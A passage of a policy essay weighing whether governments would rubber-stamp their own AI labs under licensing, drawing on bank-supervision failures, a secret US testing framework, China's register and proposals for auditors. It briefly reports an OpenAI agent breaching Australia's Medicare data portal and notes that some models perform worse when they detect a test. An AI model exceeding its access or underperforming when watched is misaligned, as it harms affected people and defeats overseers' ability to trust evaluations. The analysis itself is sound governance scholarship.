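Both labs had their models back on general sale within three weeks of the government's intervention, but neither approval was automatic, since both labs had to change something first. Two cases are little evidence of how strict the government will be once the procedure is routine. Altman expects the next round to be "much smoother". A smoother round might mean that officials and companies have learned how to test a model efficiently, or that officials have stopped asking hard questions. Outsiders could tell which only if they knew what the tests are.

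In return for a predictable process, Anthropic has offered the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the official testers, and computing power for the government's own research. It also asked for these rules to become law and to apply equally to every frontier lab. The offer should make the testers better informed, but it also makes them more dependent on the company for expertise and equipment, which could lead to regulatory capture.

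### A testing framework kept secret

The framework that the June order called for was ready by 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, when Conner listed the open questions. It was unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's institute had helped to test Fable before its release, and a ban on sharing would end this access, the only kind that a foreign authority has.

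Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four parts of the government on 1 September to obtain the framework and related records. Allen (2026) gives the group's account in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The group then narrowed its request to a few items, including the framework's text, the documents naming the "trusted partners" who get early access, and the legal authority for the scheme.

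On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that this came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The office had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government relied on exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws and internal deliberations.

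Some of this secrecy is defensible. Publishing a list of dangerous abilities and their tests could help attackers, and a lab that knew the test questions could train its model to pass. Bank supervisors also keep their ratings confidential, but they judge banks by public rules, and even FINMA made Credit Suisse disclose the effect of its special relief every quarter. It is hard to see why the legal authority for a voluntary scheme has to be secret.

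The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could use such a system to reward friends. It imagines officials declaring the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. Because of the secrecy, the public could not tell whether officials were playing favorites or being fair.

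### The accord and its auditors

On 29 September the administration added the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

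The auditors could supply some of the independent scrutiny that the secret framework lacks. However, the companies they check will hire them, as Wirecard hired EY, and will do so before anyone has settled the standards. The accord's commitments are also voluntary, so the government is free to do nothing if an auditor finds a problem. There are no audits to judge yet, as the first deadline had not passed in early December.

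### China's register of chatbots

China comes closest to a licence. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have applied since August 2023 to companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must assess its security and register it with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

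China's checks are demanding in some respects. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies are expected to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable. But much of the standard concerns political content, especially anything that might threaten the Communist Party's rule. The measures do not cover services offered only outside China, and testing for political content does little to protect foreigners who download Chinese models.

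The register doesn't show whether China rubber-stamps its labs, because the regulator publishes the services it has accepted but not those it has rejected. China's example does suggest that a state can be strict with companies it is proud of. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping invited the founder of DeepSeek, the country's best-known lab, to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs, yet DeepSeek's chatbot must still avoid subjects the censors forbid. The government was strict about what it feared at home, as the American government was in its order against Fable.

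### The Medicare breach

The best-known harm abroad so far occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

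Also in June, American officials held back GPT-5.6 to test its security. They were focused on the release of a new model, but the breach shows that a lab's agents can cause trouble in another country whether or not its next model is released.

Whether the American government favoured OpenAI here depends on when its officials learned of the breach. If they knew in June and kept quiet, they shielded the company from a foreign government, much as Iceland's central bank shielded Icelandic banks when it reassured the Bank of England about them. If they found out as late as the Australians did, it was OpenAI that kept quiet, and the American government was partly to blame because it relied on voluntary reporting.

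The three-month delay fits both explanations. Either way, Australia was in a weaker position than a host bank supervisor is under the Basel standards. No comparable agreement between governments specifies who must warn a country when a foreign lab's agent has entered its systems, or how soon.

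## How far the evidence from banks carries over to AI labs

The fear that governments will wave their own labs through rests on this argument:

1. Home regulators favour national champions when much of the cost falls abroad.
2. Frontier AI labs are national champions, and much of the harm they could do would fall abroad.
3. Licensing leaves the decision with the lab's home state.
4. So approval will be a formality.

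Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments use AI rules to compete with each other and that companies try to capture those rules. In a summary for ProMarket, Lancieri and two co-authors add that Mistral partly succeeded in doing so in the EU and that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator. Several American technology companies have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator takes the lead on them for the whole EU, much as a home supervisor does under the banking passport. The summary gives no evidence for the charge of capture.

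*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) also warns of a regulatory "race to the bottom" between states. It proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. The organisation would check that a country had adopted common safety standards and could enforce them, and other countries would refuse products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. The proposal leaves licensing to each lab's home state because foreign inspectors might take a lab's secrets and a national regulator can act as a "firewall".

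Wills is less worried, and argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that AI regulators should have the powers of bank supervisors, who can read internal documents, question staff and delay a new product. Such officials may become too deferential, especially when the companies pay far better, but Wills does not think this outweighs the benefits. According to the longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, supervisors are often effective even where few people hold them to account.

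### Testing the premises

The evidence from banks supports only a weaker version of the claim that home regulators favour national champions. Their bias seems real but modest on average, and its best-supported cause is concern for local jobs and credit. Only the Danske case fits the condition that the harm falls abroad. This is worrying for AI, because a regulator may be lenient even with a lab whose failure would mainly hurt its own country.

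Governments plainly treat labs as champions, but it matters how many they have. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, counts between three and six American companies at the frontier. If Washington refused to license one lab's model, the others could keep the country ahead, so it would lose less than France would by refusing Mistral. A government with several champions can also pick favourites among them.

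The home state would control its own licence, but other countries would not have to accept it. AI labs have no equivalent of the passport that let European banks operate in other countries on a home licence. The EU applies its AI Act to any lab that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the lab is based. This would change if states agreed to rely on each other's approvals, as they already do in some industries. Trager and colleagues mention the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose rules forbid countries to repeat each other's tests. A similar rule for AI would spare labs repeated testing, but it would also leave foreign users dependent on the home state's regulator, as Icesave's foreign savers were.

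The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises held, because a regulator can favour a company by asking fewer questions or accepting weaker answers and still refuse the worst applications.

### Five refusals or none

Suppose, using invented numbers, that labs submit 100 systems for approval. A strict assessor refuses 10, an assessor half as strict refuses 5, and a third approves everything. The harm depends on how many of the 100 are unsafe. The table shows how many unsafe systems each assessor would approve if the strict one always refuses unsafe systems before safe ones, and the half-as-strict one refuses a random half of the same ten.

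| Unsafe systems among the 100 | Strict assessor | Half as strict | Rubber stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 on average | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 30 | 20 | 25 | 30 |

If only two systems are unsafe, leniency lets one more through, while the strict assessor stops both but also refuses eight safe ones. If ten are unsafe, leniency lets five more through. If thirty are unsafe, leniency again adds five, but even the strict assessor releases twenty, so the standard is a bigger problem than bias. These counts also treat all unsafe systems as equally dangerous. Where a single failure could be catastrophic, even the one extra unsafe system in the top row would be alarming.

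American state bank examiners look more like the assessor who is half as strict than like a rubber stamp. In the rotation study by Agarwal and colleagues, state examiners made a little under half as many serious downgrades as federal examiners did. If AI licensing went the same way, a lab with an unsafe system would still face a serious risk of refusal, and so would have a reason to fix the system before applying. Under a rubber stamp, labs would have no such reason and would probably submit more unsafe systems, so the table understates how much worse it is to have no refusals than to have five.

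The number of refusals alone is a poor guide to how strict a regulator is. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a licensing process modelled on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. The regulator would authorise the training of each very large model, agree with the lab on requirements and on experiments to show that the model meets them, and check the results before release. A strict regulator might rarely refuse anything under this process, because labs would change their models until they passed. Few refusals would be suspicious only if the regulator also seldom demanded changes.

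Approval can become a formality without favouritism, too. The American drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 only after the thalidomide disaster. With a short deadline and a small staff, a regulator ends up approving whatever it has not had time to examine. The American framework of 2026 gives officials at most 30 days with a model before its release.

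### What labs and large banks have in common

AI labs, like the largest banks, are few, complicated and hard for outsiders to understand. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important American banking groups, and *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* recommends something similar for AI. Such a team gets to know its company well, but it may also come to admire the people there or hope to join them. Outsiders would struggle to notice this because most of the team's work is confidential. The essay accepts that capture is more likely under this kind of supervision than under standard reports and fixed rules.

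The writing about AI regulation already shows governments' dependence on the labs' expertise. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) was among the first papers to discuss licences for frontier models in detail, and its co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Two Microsoft employees also worked on the proposal to certify countries. Few people outside the industry knew enough to write such papers, and licensing would have burdened these co-authors' own employers, so their involvement does not show bad faith. But a burden that a large lab can bear may keep a small one out. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, warns that industry could steer AI safety rules to its own advantage, which is the older kind of capture that Stigler described.

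For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about what capture would look like in American AI policy and how companies might bring it about. Such interviews help researchers know what to look for, but they cannot show how often capture happens. AI governance does not yet have research comparable to the rotation study or Lambert's work on bank lobbying.

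Rivalry between states probably creates more pressure for leniency in AI than it did in banking. Swiss ministers worried about losing business to other financial centres, while governments with AI labs also worry about military power. Lancieri and co-authors see this pressure in President Trump's decision in January 2025 to revoke several of the previous administration's AI safety measures. But rivalry does not always lead to leniency, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

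Harm from an AI lab also crosses borders more easily. Icesave savers had chosen to open an account, whereas the Australians whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent breached may never have used an OpenAI product. The share of the harm that falls at home, *h* in the earlier formula, could therefore be smaller for a lab than for any of the four financial companies.

### Harm at home, security agencies and closed markets

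A small share of a large loss can be enough to make a government act. Suppose restraining a lab would cost its home country 1 billion dollars, and a tenth of any damage would fall there. The government has a selfish reason to restrain the lab once the expected damage worldwide exceeds 10 billion dollars. Few bank failures would do that much damage, but an attack on many countries' banks or power grids might.

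American officials have already shown this kind of concern. On 7 April 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called in the chief executives of five of the country's most important banks. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, they wanted to brief the banks privately on Anthropic's Mythos model and its ability to find hidden software flaws. They had reason to do this regardless of what might happen to banks abroad.

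The risk of harm at home improves supervision only if the regulator foresees that harm. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo 2026) starts from three American banks that regulators closed in the spring of 2023, including Silicon Valley Bank. Measured by assets, unadjusted for inflation, they were the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in US history. Supervisors did not prevent these failures, even though the damage fell mostly at home, which gave them a strong reason to do so.

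A more important difference is that American security officials want control over what AI labs sell, mainly to keep dangerous abilities away from foreign adversaries. No bank supervisor in the four cases had a powerful ally in government that wanted such control over a company's products, and a lab's lawyers are unlikely to deter security officials. But these officials' aims only partly overlap with safety. They have little reason to test a model for harm to foreigners, and they may want to use a dangerous model themselves, so dangerous abilities with military value could speed up a model's approval.

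Other states can also close their markets, and companies sometimes give up business in large ones. The ProMarket summary notes that Google and Meta left China rather than comply with its censorship, and that Meta and Apple have held back new AI models from Europe, citing legal uncertainty. A smaller country would find it harder to turn away a model that its businesses depend on. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* advises Britain to cover foreign labs in its law, but accepts that the government must balance its own reach against its reliance on others.

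Most such countries would also need better rules first. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 define which models or systems they mean to govern. Only the EU and South Korea set a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself. The others use a written description or the kind of content a system produces, and neither would help an official decide whether a particular frontier model is too dangerous to admit.

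A closed market does not protect against foreign criminals who use the model, stolen copies of it, or the risks from models that a lab uses only internally. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* expects the most serious risks to come from these internal models.

### Nothing like a capital ratio

Haselmann and colleagues could measure leniency in Germany because two banks had each scored the same borrower. AI has no agreed measure of this kind. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests three, modelled on the Basel rules for banks. The first multiplies the computing power used to train a model by how independently it acts and how widely it reaches. The second counts hours of expert testing, and the third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

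The testing measure shows how much room a friendly regulator would have. Mehta multiplies each tester's hours by a weight for independence and a weight for access. The access weight runs from 1 for full access to the model's internals down to 0.2 for someone who can only put questions to it. If a lab's own staff test a model for 1,000 hours with full access, a regulator who rates their independence at 0.3 counts 300 hours, and one who rates it at 0.9 counts 900. A fully independent outside group that spends 1,000 hours putting questions to the model, without access to its internals, adds 200. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders, and nobody has settled the independence weights either, so both regulators could defend their choice.

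Capital ratios can mislead too, as Credit Suisse's did. But the Swiss inquiry could later calculate what the parent bank's ratio would have been without FINMA's concession, and anyone can compare that figure with the requirement. An inquiry into an AI licence would have to rely mostly on officials' judgements. It would also struggle to tell whether the regulator had been lenient or deceived, because some models perform worse on a test when they detect that it is one. Certified Safe, which favours licensing, lists choosing requirements and designing reliable experiments among the main unsolved problems.

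### A regulator that punishes its labs

A regulator with wide discretion and no agreed measure can also be too hard on a lab, and for bad reasons. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for a particular technology invite biased and selective enforcement, as well as capture by the largest companies, and prefers general law such as liability for harm. Wills, who supports supervision, also lists arbitrary decisions among its risks. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 may be an example, though the government's motive is disputed.

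We can learn little from the four financial cases about how common such punishment is, because all of them became famous for supervision that failed to stop something. A government can also favour some labs while punishing others. If it refused none of 50 applications from friendly labs and 10 of 50 from unfriendly ones, it would refuse as many in total as the strict assessor in the table. Its overall record would look sound, even though it approved half the labs without real scrutiny.

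Some proposals would therefore move decisions away from politicians. An analysis in Lawfare discusses a self-regulatory organisation like those that oversee American stockbrokers, with a non-profit board that the president could not dismiss. A government agency would still approve its rules and hear appeals. Bessent's plan for such a body would reportedly give that role to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has long overseen self-regulators but lacks the technical expertise to evaluate AI models.

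*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes competing private certifiers, which the government would authorise and oversee. Labs that volunteered for certification would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition would make it harder for an official to persecute a lab, but it could also draw labs to the most lenient certifier, as Countrywide was drawn to the Office of Thrift Supervision. Ball includes safeguards against this, and the plan depends heavily on whether they work.

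### Recusal and mixed teams

Keeping interested parties out of the decision would not have changed the European Banking Authority's 2019 vote on Denmark and Estonia, but such a recusal rule is still worth having inside an AI regulator. Mehta, for example, would let lab staff serve on the expert groups that respond to newly discovered dangers, but would have them recuse themselves where necessary.

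It is harder to see how a state could recuse itself from licensing its own lab. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving places on an international board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Those countries would then judge each other's regulators. Bank supervisors were too lenient with colleagues who might one day judge them, but the United States and China are rivals and could judge each other too harshly. Neither would readily accept the other's judgment.

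The evidence for supervisory teams drawn from several countries is somewhat better. Large German banks' risk weights rose a little more where the ECB's teams had a proper mix of nationalities, although other differences between the banks may explain this. The obstacle in AI is secrecy, because a foreign inspector could learn methods that would be very valuable to a competitor in the inspector's own country. Close allies may still be able to form such teams. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before its release, but had no formal say in whether Anthropic could release it.

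A single country can get some of the benefit by mixing agencies instead of nationalities. Wills recommends moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, giving several agencies overlapping duties, and examining the same issue at every company at once. The last of these would help show whether an agency is easier on one lab than on the others. Overlapping duties need more care, since they falsely reassured both supervisors of Danske's branch. Two AI agencies would check each other better if each tested the model and wrote down its verdict before they talked.

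### The right to refuse and published findings

A host country's right to refuse a foreign firm does more to limit the damage from a lenient home regulator, because it works even if the home regulator does not change. The Dutch authorities had no such right over Icesave. But the right helps little if the host prefers not to use it, and Britain's financial supervisor gave up most of the control it had over Icesave.

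Aviation gives a clearer example of the right in use. The FAA checks whether other countries' regulators meet international standards and can bar a country's airlines if its regulator does not. Other countries can do the same to the United States. Certified Safe praises the FAA's record, noting that American commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010. That figure leaves out two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people after the FAA had approved the aircraft. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, the EU a day later, and the FAA, the home regulator of a national champion, a day after that.

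Refusing an AI model before anything has gone wrong would be harder, because a government would have to give up something useful based on a forecast. It would also need people who could test the model. Trager and colleagues think that trade law permits such refusals if they are not arbitrary or disguised protectionism. They also propose certifying only countries that are willing to enforce the ban against others, so that enforcement would be automatic and a country would have to make an effort to avoid it. That might protect small countries from pressure if the largest markets joined.

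Hosts need information to judge a home regulator, so publication matters most to them. *Reverse regulatory capture*, another LessWrong essay, recommends that AI regulators disclose their decisions. Some international bodies already publish judgements of countries. The International Civil Aviation Organization reports how far each state complies with its standards, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. An essay in Fortune argues that the Task Force is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control because it combines expert review with real consequences.

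Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with the Task Force's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, though they admit that the Task Force's effect on money laundering is hard to measure. Suspicious money was still moving through Danske's Estonian branch in the first years of that period. Compliance on paper would be an even weaker sign of effectiveness in AI, where the standards are unsettled.

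Disclosures also have to be intelligible, and Credit Suisse's reports on FINMA's concession hardly were. An AI regulator could reasonably keep its exact test questions secret and still publish which model it examined, who tested it and with what access, what changes it demanded, and whether any of its own experts objected. The information also has to come out in time to be used. The European Banking Authority released its voting record long after anyone could have used it to influence the outcome.
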